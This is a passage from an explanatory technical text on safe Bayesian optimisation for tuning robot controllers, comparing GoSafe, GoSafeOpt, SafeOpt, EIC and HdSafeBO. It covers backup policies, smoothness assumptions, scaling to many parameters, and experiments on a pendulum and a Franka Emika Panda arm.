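GoSafe made 20 trials in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2. In stage 3 it interrupted most trials early, but it eventually found a second safe region with a better controller than the best SafeOpt could find. The pole did not fall in any run. The extra trials improved the controller only slightly here, but the difference in performance between regions could be much larger in other problems, as it is in the gas-turbine demonstration.

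The comparison also included expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a method that discourages risky settings but doesn't rule them out. EIC found a controller about as good as GoSafe's in both of its runs, after 28 trials with 10 failures in one and 18 trials with 7 failures in the other. It was fast partly because it used a length scale ten times as long, so each trial affected its predictions for more distant settings. EIC would be the more practical choice for a pendulum that someone can set upright again, but any one of those failures could end the experiment on a fragile robot.

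### GoSafeOpt: collecting backups along the way

GoSafe divides the state space into a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 20 values per variable, a robot with six state variables has 64 million grid states, even before pairing them with policies. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid and replaces the separate search for backups.

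GoSafeOpt relies on the fact that a policy that is safe from the normal starting state is also safe from every state on its path, because the rest of the path is the same however the robot arrived there. Each safe trial therefore provides a backup policy for every state the robot passed through, without further trials. GoSafeOpt stores these states with the policy and needs only two alternating stages, local exploration with SafeOpt and trials of uncertain policies.

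During an uncertain trial, GoSafeOpt repeatedly compares the current state $s$ with the stored states. It lets the trial continue only if there is a stored state $s_b$ with a backup policy $\theta_b$ such that

$$l_i(\theta_b)\ge L_s\big(\|s-s_b\|+\Xi\big)\quad\text{for every constraint } i.$$

Here $L_s$ limits how quickly slack can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the robot can move between checks. The same backup must satisfy every constraint, since the robot can run only one policy at a time. SafeOpt's rule for extending the safe set, by contrast, could use evidence from a different neighbour for each constraint.

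Suppose a robot arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and the computer checks it 100 times a second, so $\Xi$, the furthest it can move between checks, is 1 centimetre. Suppose also that $L_s$ is 1, only position matters, and a stored backup guarantees a clearance of 5 centimetres from a wall. The uncertain trial can then continue while the arm is within 4 centimetres of the stored state. If the next check finds the arm further away, it is still at most 5 centimetres from that state, so the backup can keep it from hitting the wall.

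GoSafeOpt has the same kind of safety guarantee as GoSafe. It also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum if its growing safe set eventually includes a policy from which SafeOpt could safely reach the optimum. The backup policies resemble the action filters discussed earlier, but a filter usually needs a model of how the robot responds to each action, whereas GoSafeOpt needs only recorded trials and a bound on how fast the state can change.

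### A robot arm in simulation and in the laboratory

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on the Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In simulation, the arm had to reach a target position, a task with six state variables and two settings to tune. A grid search, which is possible only in simulation, showed that the safe settings formed separate regions. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy, because that policy was already nearly the best in its region. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best return on the grid, well inside the tolerance of 0.1.

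Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, GoSafeOpt's trials were safe 99.9% of the time on average, which implies about four unsafe trials out of 4,000. SafeOpt had no unsafe trials. All of GoSafeOpt's failures happened during local exploration, not while it was trying uncertain policies with a backup ready. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed in a similar way if it had started in the other region. The failures therefore came from wrong predictions about which policies were safe. A wider confidence interval would have reduced the risk but slowed learning.

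In a second simulated task, with seven state variables and four settings, the arm had to follow a path as fast as possible without straying too far from it. GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 runs and clearly outperformed a version of SafeOpt designed to handle more settings. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than 15 unsafe trials on average.

On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three gains while the arm followed a path near a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, it never violated the limit on distance from the wall, and it tracked the path better than the SafeOpt version, which was also safe. Zero violations in 150 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. Two of the three gains ended at the top of their permitted range, 20% above the manufacturer's values, so even higher gains might have worked better.

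The hardware result is weaker evidence of a crossing than the first simulation. Sukhija and colleagues could not establish that the real task had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may only have jumped ahead within a single region that SafeOpt would have explored slowly. The task also had only one constraint. Few experiments have tested whether backups work as well when each must satisfy several very different limits.

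### Does crossing require unsafe policies?

These results seem to contradict the 2025 paper *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, which holds that a learner can't hope to discover disconnected safe policies if that requires running possibly unsafe ones. In the paper, a drone or racing car learns its own dynamics during one continuous run. It can adopt a plan only if the plan satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every model the data still allow. Each time it replans, the new plan must pass the same test before the learner uses it. An uncertain policy in another region fails that test, so the learner never starts it.

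GoSafe does start such a policy, but it can interrupt the policy and switch to a backup. This combination is safe even if the uncertain policy alone would cause an accident. The result is compatible with the 2025 paper, which is right about policies that a learner must certify in full before running them, because GoSafe relies on being able to abandon a policy partway through. In the car example, the policies between left and right are unsafe, but every state the car passes through while trying the right-hand route has a known backup.

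GoSafe and GoSafeOpt work in separate trials, and somebody or something has to reset the robot to its starting state after each one. The method in the 2025 paper needs no resets, which matters for a drone already in the air. It also learns how the system moves, so it can use data from one manoeuvre to plan another, whereas GoSafeOpt learns only how well each policy performs and how safe it is.

### How much depends on smoothness

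All of these guarantees assume that similar policies have similar returns and slacks. If safety could change abruptly between two neighbouring policies, a safe trial would tell the learner nothing about the next one. In the theorem for SafeOpt, the assumption enters through a number $B$, which bounds how irregular each function can be under the chosen kernel. The multiplier is

$$\sqrt{\beta}=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

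where $\sigma$ is now the noise level, $\gamma$ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $\sigma=0.1$, $\gamma=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the multiplier is about 2.6 if $B=1$ and 4.6 if $B=3$.

Setting $B$ too low invalidates the guarantee, while setting it too high slows the search. In the example with a lane slack of 0.8, raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 reduces how far the learner may move, from 0.25 to 0.12 of the length scale. Assuming a length scale twice the true one doubles the distance allowed. With a multiplier of 2, the learner would then treat policies as safe at up to 0.5 of the true length scale, where the correct lower bound on the slack is −0.61.

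In practice, researchers often set the multiplier by hand. The quadrotor tests used 2, and the pendulum test used about 1.7 with an additional safety margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. With a multiplier of 2, a policy at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 quadrotor trials had been at the edge, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. The actual risk was lower because many trials were well inside the safe set.

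Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that estimating the smoothness from the trials by maximum likelihood, the standard approach, can give intervals that miss the true function when the learner also uses the estimates to choose its next trials. If the slack is almost flat around the first few policies, the fitted length scale will be too long, and the learner may try a policy beyond a sharp drop that it failed to predict. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fix the length scale before the first trial. Data from safe policies alone can never rule out a steep drop just beyond them, so any estimate still needs an assumption about how typical the tested policies are.

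Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find plausible ranges for these settings, then refined most of them in careful experiments on the real arm. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice and cite 2022 work on learning suitable settings from earlier tasks. The 2025 paper on learning dynamics also assumes the bound on irregularity is known, so learning a system's movements accurately doesn't remove the need for such an assumption.

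### From four settings to thousands

GoSafeOpt can handle more state variables than GoSafe, but the number of policy parameters still severely limits it. Its largest test had four parameters, while the humanoid policy in the CPO experiments had about 9,000.

SafeOpt searches a finite set of candidates, and in many dimensions almost none of them are near a tested policy. Suppose each parameter ranges over one length scale, and the learner starts in the middle and may move up to 0.25 length scales. If it draws 10,000 random candidates, about 1,960 are close enough with two parameters. With ten parameters the expected number is 0.02, so the safe set usually can't grow.

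Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, also put the threshold at about ten parameters. On an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters, SafeOpt failed to expand beyond its starting points. Their method, HdSafeBO, compresses the parameters into fewer combinations (50 in this test) and searches near the best safe policy found so far. It achieved a higher return and fewer violations than the other methods they tested on this problem.

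HdSafeBO also relaxes the safety requirement by letting the user choose the minimum probability with which each trial must be safe. At a threshold of 30%, the learner may try a policy whose predicted slack is up to 0.52 standard deviations below zero. It can then jump between separate regions without any backup, because it no longer needs strong evidence of safety before a trial, but accidents are an expected part of the search. Above 50%, the method uses a pessimistic bound again and loses much of this ability.

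Wei and colleagues applied HdSafeBO to a simulated arm with 55 hand-related muscles that had to turn and hold a bottle, and to controlling human movement through electrical stimulation. Some unsafe trials may be tolerable in a simulator or under close supervision. If a single failure would destroy the robot, the practical alternative is to train a large network elsewhere and tune only a few of its settings on the robot. This limits the search to policies that those settings can produce.

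### When there is nothing to fall back on

Some good policies pass through states from which no backup could help. For example, a legged robot jumping over a ditch can't abort the jump in mid-air, even if it would have landed safely. A learner with GoSafe's guarantee will therefore never jump, and will stay on its side of the ditch however many trials it makes. Recording more backups doesn't solve this problem, though it does solve the milder one in which a rescue exists but the learner hasn't found it yet.

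Costs that build up over a trial cause another difficulty. Suppose a robot has 10 units of energy. An uncertain policy uses 6 before the learner interrupts it, and the backup then needs 5 to bring the robot home. The backup was safe when it started with a full battery, but the whole trial needs 11 units, which is 1 over the limit. Sukhija and colleagues exclude accumulated costs for this reason. Tracking the remaining budget, as described earlier, would enforce a hard limit on each trial but would add a state variable. It would not enforce a limit on the average over many trials.

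A backup policy also has to behave as it did when the learner recorded it. The theory for GoSafe and GoSafeOpt assumes that the measured state and the policy fully determine what happens next. If a gust of wind or an overheated motor changes the robot's response, a policy that was previously safe from a given state may fail from that same state. A conservative margin can absorb small disturbances, but neither method's main theorem covers random changes in the dynamics.

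If no rescue is possible, the learner needs evidence from outside the trials. Dharmaputra and colleagues observed that one safe policy in the other region is enough, because SafeOpt can then explore around it. A simulator might supply that policy if it is accurate enough for someone to trust the first trial there.

An easier version of the task might also provide evidence. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the model depend on external conditions, such as a quadrotor's flying speed, so that trials at low speed inform predictions about high speed. Two regions that are separate at high speed might be joined at low speed, and the learner could then cross at low speed and speed up gradually. The experiments with SafeOpt, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt described above did not test this approach.
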